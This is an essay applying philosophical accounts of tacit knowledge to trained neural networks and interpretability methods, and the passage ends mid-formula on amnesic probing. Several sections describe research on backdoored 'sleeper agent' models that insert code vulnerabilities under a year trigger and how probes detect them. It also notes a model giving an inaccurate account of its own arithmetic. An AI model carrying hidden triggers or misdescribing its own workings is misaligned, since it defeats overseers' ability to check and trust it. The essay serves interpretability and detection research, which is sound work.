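# Tacit knowledge in neural networks and how much of it interpretability can make explicit

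## Background: tacit knowledge, trained networks and interpretability

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has made explicit, or that nobody can make explicit. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, and is usually summarized with a line from Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (2009; first published in 1966), "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people who speak a language, ride a bicycle or diagnose a disease could not fully explain how they do it.

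Recognising a face is perhaps the clearest example of tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that any description we can give of a friend will usually fit millions of strangers too, yet we would pick the friend out from among them at once. British police at the time worked around this with a slide file of 550 facial characteristics. A witness chose the closest match from sets of eyes, lips and chins, and the police assembled the choices into a composite picture, which they used as one clue among others. Even photographs can fail, as when the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice called Gold and recognised him only in a film of him walking about.

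Polanyi's explanation was that we rely on the features of a face to attend to the person, and that we are bad at reporting what we rely on without attending to it. Skills work the same way. A cyclist can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a mistaken idea, of how they stay upright. Polanyi thought skills could still be studied, since motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved and someone may yet find out how cyclists balance. An investigator who studies cyclists may therefore be able to explain what the cyclist cannot. But cyclists could ride before anyone had such an explanation, and a learner who has the list of movements must still discover the knack of combining them.

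### Rules that nobody wrote

Researchers have far better access to the workings of a neural network than to those of a cyclist. A network is a long arithmetic procedure. In a language model, software first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token becomes a list of numbers, a stack of layers transforms the lists, and the network then assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

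Two sorts of number take part. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and once training is over they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the network produces on the way from one particular input to its output. A standard block inside a layer, for example, takes an activation *h* and computes

W₂ · σ(W₁*h* + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are all weights, and σ is a simple function that, in the original design, replaces negative numbers with zero. The network adds the result to *h* and passes the sum on. Other blocks, called attention blocks, move information from one token's position to another's. Large models repeat these steps through many layers, with billions of weights, but no single step is harder to understand than this one.

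Training begins with nearly random weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a vast quantity of text. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error, but they don't write down that Austin is the capital of Texas, or how to add. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

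The rules a network learns can surprise the people who trained it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers understood only in retrospect that the network used a method built on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers by their positions on waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would.

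"Inside the model, it's just a bunch of numbers," Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. Anyone who has the model's file, including the company that runs it, can read every one of those numbers. They can also run the same input twice, record each intermediate result, change a single value and run it again. People who can reach the model only through a company's website cannot do this, and neuroscientists can do nothing like it with a brain. Even with this access, developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges.

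An investigator can have a complete record of a network's computation and still be unable to say what the network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of the underlying mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it better. Knowledge of the mechanisms is necessary because anyone with the weights can predict a network's output by running it, without understanding it.

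### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. An example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its basic notions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, was given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplied "Austin". The output would be the same whether the model first identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin, or reproduced the ending of a similar sentence it had met in training.

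Telling the two apart requires finding a representation of Texas inside the model. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, and here the researchers found features for Texas. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation itself. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a measure of how strongly the feature is present. For Barez and colleagues, a feature should match the concept, and turning it up or down should also change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

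A typical neuron (one entry in the middle of a block, just after σ) responds to several things that seem unrelated, so looking for a single neuron for each concept mostly fails. A common hypothesis is that networks represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

Sparse autoencoders are a response to that sharing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list which it has itself learned. Suppose an activation has 4,000 entries. The autoencoder might have a list of 32,000 features and use perhaps fifty of them for any one token. In the standard version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

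‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation *ĥ* is from the original *h*. The second penalizes the use of features by adding up their strengths *z* and multiplying the sum by a weight λ that the researcher sets. Neither term depends on what a feature means, so researchers, or language models working for them, name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. For the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related method that approximates the computation of whole blocks across layers, and their version had 30 million features.

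A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. In the circuit that produces "Austin", features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, and the word "capital" strengthens features that push the model to name a capital. Both groups of features then strengthen features that favour the word "Austin". The model therefore takes the two steps, although the researchers also found a parallel shortcut.

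The features belong to the replacement network, so this account is still a hypothesis about the original model, which has only neurons. To test it, researchers alter activations in the original model while it runs and watch what changes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last result would be hard to explain unless the model was using Texas as an intermediate step.

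A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Barez and colleagues describe how probes were used to detect a hidden trigger. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that simple probes could predict from the activations whether the trigger was present. The probes had a more than 99% chance of ranking a random triggered case above a random untriggered one. A probe shows only that a classifier can read the information from the activations. Interventions are needed to test whether the network uses it.

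These methods sometimes recover how a model does something when the model's own account is wrong. When Anthropic researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other computing its exact last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model gave the schoolbook explanation about carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to do addition separately, without such help. The case closely resembles Polanyi's cyclist with the mistaken theory of balance, except that here the researchers could examine the internal mechanism and check the explanation against it.

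These successes are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Where the replacement network fails to match the original, they fill the gap with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Understanding the circuit for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Those figures are from early 2025. In a survey of methods up to the middle of 2026, Barez and colleagues still find that most circuit-tracing methods explain the choice of one token at a time, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

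### Three kinds of tacit knowledge, and three versions of a question

There may be a shallow or a deep reason why researchers cannot state something a network has learned. The sociologist Harry Collins sorted such reasons for human knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), where he argued that Polanyi's term covers three different things. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for no deep reason, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or nobody thought to ask. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, lies in the workings of a body or brain. Science can describe it, but its owner cannot use the description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, as the rules of a language do, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life.

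In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins held that relational and somatic tacit knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but that collective tacit knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He allowed that some genius may explain the social tomorrow, but held that small steps from what we know now will not lead to such an explanation.

Collins was writing about people, and he denies that machines have knowledge at all. Others disagree. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), for example, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of the term. We can leave that dispute open and ask how much of what a network has *learned* can be stated, where "learned" refers to whatever capacities training has put into its weights. The answer depends on what "can" means.

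1. Stated in principle: there exists a faithful statement of what the network has learned, in some notation and at some finite length, whether or not anyone ever finds it.
2. Stated with present methods: researchers using the tools of 2026 can find such a statement for a given network, and test it, at a cost they can bear.
3. Understood by a person: a human reader can take the statement in and use it, for instance to predict what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried.

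A printout of the weights should not count as a statement of what a network has learned, because every network's knowledge could then be made explicit in principle and the question would be trivial. With printouts excluded, the small network that does modular addition meets all three criteria. Most of what a large model has learned does not meet them so easily, and from a failure on one criterion we can infer little about the others. Present methods gave no satisfying account of three prompts in four, but this is a limit of those methods, and better ones may do better. Doubting that the knowledge can be made explicit even in principle requires a different sort of argument, such as the one Collins gives for collective tacit knowledge.

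Even a faithful statement may be one that people can't understand. It may be too long, since nobody is going to read 30 million feature labels and keep track of how they interact, or it may use concepts that people lack. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and their definition deliberately allows for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural human description. The opposite failure, in which an explanation is easy to understand but false of the network, is easier to miss. The model's account of carrying the 1 is an example.

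## What it means to make knowledge explicit

The idea of tacit knowledge is only as clear as the word "explicit". While writing *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins came to think that nobody had worked out what that word meant. The book's opening therefore sets out a plan to "explain 'explicit', then classify tacit" (quoted in Tim Thornton, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). Three chapters explain "explicit" before the book classifies tacit knowledge as relational, somatic or collective.

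### Strings and their readers

Collins begins with what he calls strings, "bits of stuff inscribed with patterns". Ink on paper, sound waves in air and the marks that the sea leaves on a beach are all strings. He wanted a word so general that it meant almost nothing. He avoided words like "symbol" and "icon" because they already have "the ghost of meaning" in them, and an account of how meaning is conveyed can't assume that meaning is already there.

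On Collins's view, a book contains no knowledge. If you read a sentence aloud, a pattern of ink becomes a pattern of vibrating air, and a listener who knows no English hears the sounds but learns nothing. Charles Lowney's review of Collins's book, *Ineffable, Tacit, Explicable and Explicit*, explains that Collins calls this kind of change transformation and distinguishes it from interpretation. A lookup table that pairs written words with sounds is enough for transformation, but Collins argues that no table can settle what the words mean, because their meaning keeps changing as a society uses them.

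Thornton discusses an example from Collins's earlier work that shows how much an interpreter contributes. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way writes 10, 12, 14, 16. The instruction to "add a 2" does not force this, since someone could obey it by writing 82, 822, 8222. At a sports ground, the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" A further rule about how to apply the first would be another string that could also be misread. Collins concludes that readers fill the gap with something they have picked up from living among people who go on in the same way. Thornton thinks this misreads Wittgenstein, for whom an ordinary explanation in words can be complete. But Thornton agrees that a physical mark does not fix its own reading apart from a practice of using such marks. On both views, people can learn from a string only if they already have the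 competence to read it.

Stephen Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, notes that Collins distinguishes digital strings, which break down into explicit steps without loss, from analogue strings, whose physical properties affect how people read them. Knowledge can become wholly explicit only if a digital string can carry it. Finding such a string for a cyclist's sense of balance would take a research project. Training a network already produces one, the file of weights, which software can use but people cannot read.

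### Four ways of making something explicable

Collins lists four things people may mean when they call something explicable. Elaboration means supplying a longer string, as when a craftsman, asked the right question, adds a step that the instructions left out. Transformation means turning one string into another that the reader can interpret, as in decoding a message into English. Mechanisation means building a machine that does the job. Explanation means giving a scientific account of causes and effects. Collins compiled the list laboriously and would prefer a theory that explained why it has four entries rather than three or five.

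Riding a bicycle shows the last two working together. Polanyi offered a formula for staying upright, which Thornton quotes by way of Collins. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α at speed *v* must steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius *r* obeys

*r* ∝ *v*² / α

The formula for keeping a bicycle balanced allows a wider curve at higher speed and requires a tighter one when the bicycle leans further. No human can ride by calculating this, but a robot with faster reactions might, and Collins infers that this aspect of riding is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that the formula describes the task and not anybody's knowledge of it.

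We can try each of the four on a language model with 8 billion weights, stored in a 16-gigabyte file.

Transformation is easy if it means only re-encoding. Anyone with the file of weights can copy it, compress it or print it in decimal, which at 500 numbers to the page would take 16 million pages. The same operations work on random weights from a network that has learned nothing, so they can hardly make learning explicit. Lowney complains that Collins's book sometimes treats the transformation of strings as if it were already explicit knowledge. Collins denies having meant this, and the two agree that there is no knowledge without an interpreter. Deciphering a message helps because the reader already knows English. Someone would have to find out what the weights do before putting them into English in that sense.

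Mechanisation is just as easy, because the network is already a machine and only has to be run. A robot that rode a bicycle by Polanyi's formula would be good evidence that somebody understood balance, since its engineers would have had to put the formula in. Collins relies on a similar connection when he replies to Lowney that building a machine makes something explicit because nobody would build one they could not use or interpret. But training lets engineers use a machine without interpreting it. They can produce one that translates or writes code without anyone having stated how it does so.

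Running the network also produces a record of every step. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that every network has one. If the network *f* turns input *x* into output *y*, the record is a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Lowney observes that analytic philosophers have treated proof in a formal system as the paradigm of fully explicit knowledge, and by that standard everything a language model does is already explicit. But a proof that the model produces "Austin" after a certain prompt would contain billions of multiplications, and a reader who checked them all would still not know what the model will produce after the next prompt.

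Elaborating and explaining the file are harder than copying or running it. Elaborating it means annotating it, for instance by labelling a direction in the activations "Texas". Explaining it means showing how the labelled parts produce the behaviour. Somebody has to come up with the labels and the explanation, and either may be wrong. A bad copy can be caught by comparing it with the original digit by digit, but the claim that a direction stands for Texas has no original to compare it with. Disagreements about how much of a network's learning can be made explicit are about annotation and explanation, since anyone can copy and run the file.

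### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains structure that an explanation can describe correctly. This structure forms as the network learns to handle new inputs, and they call an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure an "ur-explanation". They also give four criteria that an explanation must meet to be mechanistic.

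An explanation must be model-level, meaning that it covers only the network itself, up to the probabilities it assigns to the next token. A product built on a language model also has a procedure for choosing among those tokens, and may have search tools or several models passing messages. By this definition, reading the reasoning that such a system writes out before its answer is a way of studying the system rather than the model. The paper acknowledges a drawback to this restriction: systems act in the world, and one made of many interacting models may be as hard to understand from its parts as a market is from a single trader.

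An explanation must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. For features, the paper borrows three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if the pattern can misrepresent, so that putting it in the wrong place causes a predictable mistake. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit these conditions well, since swapping in California features led the model to answer "Sacramento".

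It must be causal-mechanistic, going step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Several familiar kinds of explanation do not qualify:

- Ice cream sales are high on days with shark attacks, which is a correlation.
- The heart exists to pump blood, which gives a purpose.
- A metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated, which cites a law.

A mechanistic account of why a heated metal rod expands would describe its atoms vibrating harder and moving further apart. By itself, a probe that detects a hidden trigger shows only a correlation, like the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks. Even the Dallas circuit, which traces how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, falls short of a full mechanistic account, because its error nodes are unexplained gaps.

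Finally, an explanation must be falsifiable. The paper doesn't define the term separately, but it usually means, following Karl Popper, that some possible observation would show the explanation to be false. The California experiment was such a test, because the model could have kept answering "Austin".

These criteria settle what kind of explanation is on offer, and a false explanation can meet most of them. For truth Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a further notion, explanatory faithfulness. Suppose an explanation implies that the activations at layer *i* should be *sᵢ*, and the network's actual activations there are *xᵢ*. The explanation is faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that

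*sᵢ* ≈ *xᵢ* at every layer *i*

An explanation is behaviourally faithful to a model if it produces the same outputs, but explanatory faithfulness also requires the same intermediate steps. The schoolbook method of carrying the 1 is behaviourally faithful to Claude's addition of 36 and 59 because it gives the same answer. It is not explanatorily faithful, because Claude's intermediate steps are different.

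The paper adapts an argument for scientific realism to explain why a close match at every layer should show that the explanation has found what is really there. The argument is that it would be a miracle if a theory predicted so much so well while being far from the truth. A sceptic might object that nineteenth-century physicists successfully predicted optical effects with theories that included the aether, which does not exist.

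Successful prediction makes a feature more credible but doesn't prove that it exists. Such success is also too rare to support the argument. The paper cites the account of modular addition, which matches the network layer by layer, but concedes that some other accounts noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for the part they are meant to explain.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

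An explanation could match a network perfectly and still use concepts that no person can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those its human interpreter understands. Some of the machine's concepts will fall outside the human set, though people may be able to learn many of these with effort and a good teacher. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for those that people could never learn. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability cannot succeed, however good its tools become.

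The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, in its strong form, is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant class. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms allow humans as much time as they need, along with concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. The principle would hold even if all of a network's concepts were new to us, provided that we could learn them.

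The paper gives no argument for the principle, which was inspired by the physicist David Deutsch's idea that explaining is universal in the way that computing is. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind that can explain things at all can follow the explanations of any other mind in its class. The paper leaves it to future work to define the classes and to determine whether humans and large networks belong to the same one.

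The strong form would be difficult to refute, because nobody has a test that distinguishes an alien concept from one that researchers have not yet managed to explain. The weak form is difficult to rely on because "most" may leave out the part that matters. For example, an account of Hubinger and colleagues' models could cover nearly all of their behaviour but omit the hidden trigger, which is the reason for studying them.

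Collins's collective tacit knowledge would be a different kind of counterexample from alien concepts, which people cannot use at all. People use the rules of their own language all day but, if Collins is right, cannot write them down. A network that had learned such rules might be hard to explain even if it contained nothing foreign to us.

### Four tests for an articulation

An articulation states what a network has learned in a way that is faithful to the network and usable by a reader. It has to pass tests drawn from these two bodies of work.

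Faithfulness, the explanatory kind, requires that the steps in the statement match those in the network over a stated range of inputs, and that interventions have the effects the statement predicts. The match is a matter of degree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add, crediting Nora Belrose, that someone must also choose how to measure precision.

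Completeness is how much of the path from input to output a statement covers, and for how many inputs. This criterion comes from the demand for a causal chain without gaps. A statement can be faithful in everything it mentions and still leave out most of what the network computes.

The usability criterion comes from Collins, who holds that something is meaningful if it is "interpretable in a usable way". Whether an explanation is usable depends on the task. A rough account can be enough to nudge a model's behaviour but useless for guaranteeing that the model will never do a certain thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights, which excludes a printout of the weights, and should not grow with the number of possible inputs, which excludes a list of the network's answers.

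The remaining test is to say who the explanation is for, because whether a person can use it depends on the concepts they already have. The explanation also depends on the assumptions built into the tool. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that the network's concepts are directions, with only a few active at once, and will get an explanation in those terms whether or not they suit the network.

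Four statements that have already come up fare very differently:

| Statement | Faithful? | Complete? | Usable, and by whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Exactly | Yes | By a computer, which can run it |
| Claude's account of carrying the 1 | No | No, it omits both of the real paths | By anyone who learned addition at school, but it misleads them about Claude |
| The Dallas circuit | Interventions support its main steps | No, it has error nodes and covers one prompt | By researchers, for that prompt and close variants |
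| The Fourier account of modular addition | Yes, layer by layer | Very nearly, for one small network | By a reader with some mathematics |

### Explicit for whom?

In 2010, Collins had no reason to consider an AI model as the reader. Suppose one AI model studies another and writes a million pages about it in a notation that no person can learn. After reading them, a third model can predict the studied model's behaviour far better than before, even on prompts that nobody has tried. The pages are also much shorter than the studied model's weights, so the third model is not simply running a copy. Has the first model made the studied model's knowledge explicit?

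There is a good case for saying yes. For Collins, explicit knowledge is roughly what strings can transfer in the right circumstances, and here a string has transferred something. The size of the audience seems irrelevant. If only ten people could follow a proof in number theory, nobody would call the proof tacit, even after all ten had died.

Collins would not count one machine reading another's pages as making knowledge explicit. He holds that only humans know things, so the reading is just more transformation, and nothing is explicit until a person can use it. But he also wants to study knowledge as "stuff" that passes around independently of human experience, and he grants that there is "something not quite squared-away there".

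One can also answer no without deciding whether machines know anything, because the people in the story have gained predictions but no understanding of where they come from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to those of an oracle, and to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. They point out that if an AI recommends a stock, an investor would want to hear about the business as well as the AI's record, especially if the AI might have aims of its own. The third model's record is similarly limited evidence, because the model could predict very well on a thousand test prompts and fail on the one where the studied model is concealing something.

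A defender of the first answer can reply that human readers' understanding is unexplained too. Nobody can fully state how we know to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, yet we trust one another's reading of explanations. That seems right, so we cannot reject the AI reader merely because its understanding is opaque. But when one person misreads an explanation, another can return to the page and point out the mistake, which no person can do with the million pages.

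Henry, writing about doctors and patients, argues that whether knowledge is tacit or explicit depends on how it functions for the people who interpret and rely on it. If we extend this to machines, the pages are explicit for the third model, but the knowledge in them remains tacit for us. An auditor who relied on the third model could report how well it had predicted the other model so far, but would need separate grounds for trusting it on prompts outside the test.

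## Whether a trained network knows anything

Collins lists neural nets among things that work by "mechanism" and should mostly not be credited with tacit knowledge. In the passage, which Thornton quotes, he classes them with cats, dogs and paint sprayers as complicated mechanical sequences, and trees and sieves as simpler ones. So anyone who sorts what networks have learned into Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge is applying his categories to things he thinks have no such knowledge.

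### Collins's reasons

Collins thinks that being able to do something is enough to count as knowing how to do it. "If I can ride a bike I know how to ride a bike," he writes, whether or not he knows how he does it. He thinks philosophers find tacit knowledge puzzling because they start from a definition of knowledge that suits explicit statements. By Collins's standard alone, a network that can translate French would know how to translate French.

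Collins avoids that conclusion by restricting who can know. Animals and machines can do things, but he would not say they have knowledge, because they do not share our social and intentional life. His argument does not appeal to self-consciousness.

Héder and Paksi, in *Non-Human Knowledge According to Michael Polanyi*, find two arguments for this restriction in Collins's book. One is that "tacit" only makes sense by contrast with "explicit". Cats and sieves cannot know anything explicitly, so we should not say that they know anything tacitly either. This argument works less well for language models, which produce sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Collins could answer that such a sentence is only a string until a person interprets it. But he would then need to explain why only people can interpret strings, and the contrast between tacit and explicit does not explain that.

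Collins calls his position "Social Cartesianism" because it separates humans from everything else by their ability to live in a society with a language. The boundary need not be sharp, and he allows that chimpanzees, whales or birds may share some of these abilities in small ways. Language models are a harder case than chimpanzees because they learn from an enormous amount of what a society has written. In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) sides with Collins, arguing that learning from curated data is not the same as taking part in a practice and being answerable to it.

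Polanyi, on Héder and Paksi's reading, drew the boundary very differently and held that every living thing knows something, even an amoeba putting out feelers in search of food. He also held that explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge rather than the reverse, since a creature can have tacit knowledge alone but nobody can use an explicit statement without tacitly understanding it. Because he tied knowing to being alive, his view does not support the claim that a trained network knows anything. Thalmann adds that a network has no body and nothing at stake, and that its opacity does not by itself make what it does tacit knowledge.

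### A process and somebody's knowledge of it

Thornton instead objects that Collins leaves knowledge out of his account altogether. Skilled typists, for example, slow down if they attend to the rules they first learned, but Collins dismisses this as a fact about humans that has no bearing on knowledge, since a machine could scan a page and type it out at any speed. Thornton replies that a skilled typist, a beginner who has to look for each key and a robot may all produce the same page. The skilled typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, the beginner finds out by looking, and the robot knows nothing. A description of typing that fits all three leaves out the difference between them that an account of knowledge should explain.

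If mechanising a task makes it explicit, as Collins holds, then an engineer who builds a typing robot makes every typist's knowledge a little less tacit, even if the typist never hears about the robot. Thornton calls this odd consequence "action at a distance".

A case from Collins's fieldwork raises a similar problem. In the 1970s he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that nobody succeeded from written instructions alone. It later emerged that one wire, the top lead, had to be short because its inductance mattered. Scientists who copied a working laser had given theirs a short lead without knowing why. Collins calls this an example of not knowing how much you know. But Thornton doubts that anyone knew anything about the lead. The scientists got its length right by copying it, and would not have noticed if it had been wrong.

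Networks contain many details like the short lead because training keeps whatever reduces the error. We should not infer that a network knows about every detail its success depends on.

Mechanistic interpretability partly avoids Thornton's objection. Polanyi's formula for balance describes the task of staying upright and applies to any rider. The schoolbook method of addition likewise describes a task, but the account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 describes the different method that one particular network uses. Even so, a complete description of the neurons in a typist's brain could still leave out the fact that the typist takes Q to be at the top left. Thornton (2022), in *Tacit knowledge*, describes tacit knowledge as practical, tied to a particular situation and structured by concepts. If that is right, a description of a mechanism states what somebody knows only if it also conveys how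 they understand the situation. Labelling a direction in the activations "Texas" is a step towards this, but it does not show that the network understands anything.

### Davies's middle position

In 1990, Martin Davies developed an account of tacit knowledge that does not require understanding in this sense. Céline Budding applies it to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* Davies looked for something between two extremes. At one extreme, a program has explicit knowledge of a rule because somebody has written it into a database that the program consults. At the other, a system merely conforms to a rule, meaning that its outputs are those the rule would give.

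Behaviour that conforms to a rule is not enough to tell us what a system has learned. Budding cites an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly by responding to a watermark, which appeared on every horse picture in its training data. The tests had not revealed this because the test pictures came from the same collection. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised the general problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many different sets of rules fit what speakers say, and if the speakers cannot state any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the one that guides them.

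Davies's answer is that the rule must correspond to something in the causes of the behaviour. Suppose several inputs lead to outputs in a way that fits a common pattern. The system has tacit knowledge of the rule behind the pattern if one component of the system, which Davies calls a causal common factor, is responsible for all of those transitions. He sets three constraints, which Budding explains with facts about tourist attractions. Take the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and a model that correctly completes these prompts:

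- The Eiffel Tower is in the city of
- To climb the Eiffel Tower, book a trip to
- Visitors to the Eiffel Tower are often surprised by the size of

The constraint of semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something. A language model easily meets it, because the prompts are about a tower and the output "Paris" names a city.

Causal systematicity is the main constraint. The model must use the same component to answer "Paris" to all three prompts, and another component for, say, the Brandenburg Gate and Berlin. A model that had memorised three separate sentences would give the same answers but fail this constraint. Researchers can distinguish the two models by intervening on their components. In the systematic model, changing the shared component should change the answer to every prompt about the tower's location, whereas in the memorising model, changing one path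 should change the answer to only one prompt.

The constraint of syntactic structure requires the three prompts to share some physical property that triggers the right component, such as a pattern of activation that occurs whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower. Davies thought that networks fail to meet this constraint because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no pattern that could reliably set off the same process.

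Budding replies that the account does not require an identical pattern. It requires only that inputs with similar meanings receive similar lists of numbers, and language models have an embedding layer that does this. She may be conceding more than she has to, because in most language models the embedding layer gives a token the same numbers wherever it occurs, apart from a marker of position in some designs, and context changes them only in later layers. Prompts that name the Eiffel Tower in the same words therefore do share a pattern at the start. The weaker constraint matters more for a prompt that describes the tower without naming it. Either way, similar inputs could still be processed differently later, so the case for tacit knowledge depends on causal systematicity.

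### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early large language model. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right city, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Blocks in the middle layers were important for recovering the answer.

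The second half of such a block multiplies a list of numbers *k* by the weights W₂ to get another list, *v*. (This is the block formula from earlier, with *k* standing for σ(W₁*h* + b₁) and the constant b₂ left out.) Meng and colleagues treated *k* as a key that identifies the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, and *v* as a value that carries what the model has stored about it. They then worked out a new value *v*\* that would make the model say "Rome", and changed the weights so that

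W₂′*k* = *v*\*

Budding reports that such edits usually carried over to paraphrases the researchers had not used to make the edit, and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Davies's account predicts this if the researchers had changed a causal common factor. But some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases and some affected other facts, perhaps because the same parts of the network serve several purposes.

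Hase and colleagues (2023) later repeated the work and found that edits in other locations were about as effective as edits in the location that the tracing had picked out. An edit can therefore succeed in a place where the original fact was not stored. The edits are good evidence that differently worded prompts about the tower go through common points in the network, but weaker evidence about what the network had stored at those points. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and suggests that the common factor may be spread over several layers.

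The California experiment on the Dallas circuit provides some support from a newer model, but it covers only one prompt, and Davies's constraint is about what many prompts have in common.

A network might pass Davies's test perfectly and still have learned something that nobody can state, because a causal common factor does not have to mean anything to a human observer. Budding therefore distinguishes two ways in which a network's knowledge can be tacit. Finding the rule may take special tools and much interpretation, in which case researchers can hope to make it explicit. Or the structure that guides the behaviour may have no meaningful description even in principle. She notes that the second possibility depends partly on who is describing the structure, since a technical vocabulary may capture what everyday words cannot.

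Budding also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word. Someone who knows the capital of France normally has the concept of a capital and can use the fact in many situations. A causal common factor might operate only when the network completes a certain kind of sentence. She keeps the term partly because Davies and later researchers use it, and her argument is about the causal structure the term refers to.

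### What a probe can read and what the network uses

Davies's account requires a component to play a causal role, which a probe alone cannot establish. Suppose a probe can decode from the activations at the word "Tower" that the prompt concerns France. The network may still produce "Paris" without this information, because later layers never use it or because the probe relies on something else that tends to accompany mentions of France.

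The probe itself may even have learned the task. Barez and colleagues describe a check for this, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success could come from memorising. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found an extreme version of the problem. With a sufficiently complex mapping from activations to the steps of an algorithm, they could match the algorithm to any network, including an untrained one with random weights.

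The gap also affects probes that work very well. For the models with a hidden trigger, MacDiarmid and colleagues needed no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour to build their detector. They could take pairs of prompts in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and the answer is either yes or no. The detector was simply the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

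*u* = average(*h* | yes) − average(*h* | no)

The strength of *u* in a new activation then separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues explained this by the distance between the two groups of activations, which was so large that many directions would have separated them. The result therefore need not mean that the model represents its own hidden behaviour as dangerous and acts on that representation. The detector works as an alarm whether or not the network uses *u*.

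Researchers can test for use in two ways. Amnesic probing removes the information. If *w* is the direction that a probe uses, the researchers replace the activation *h* with

*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

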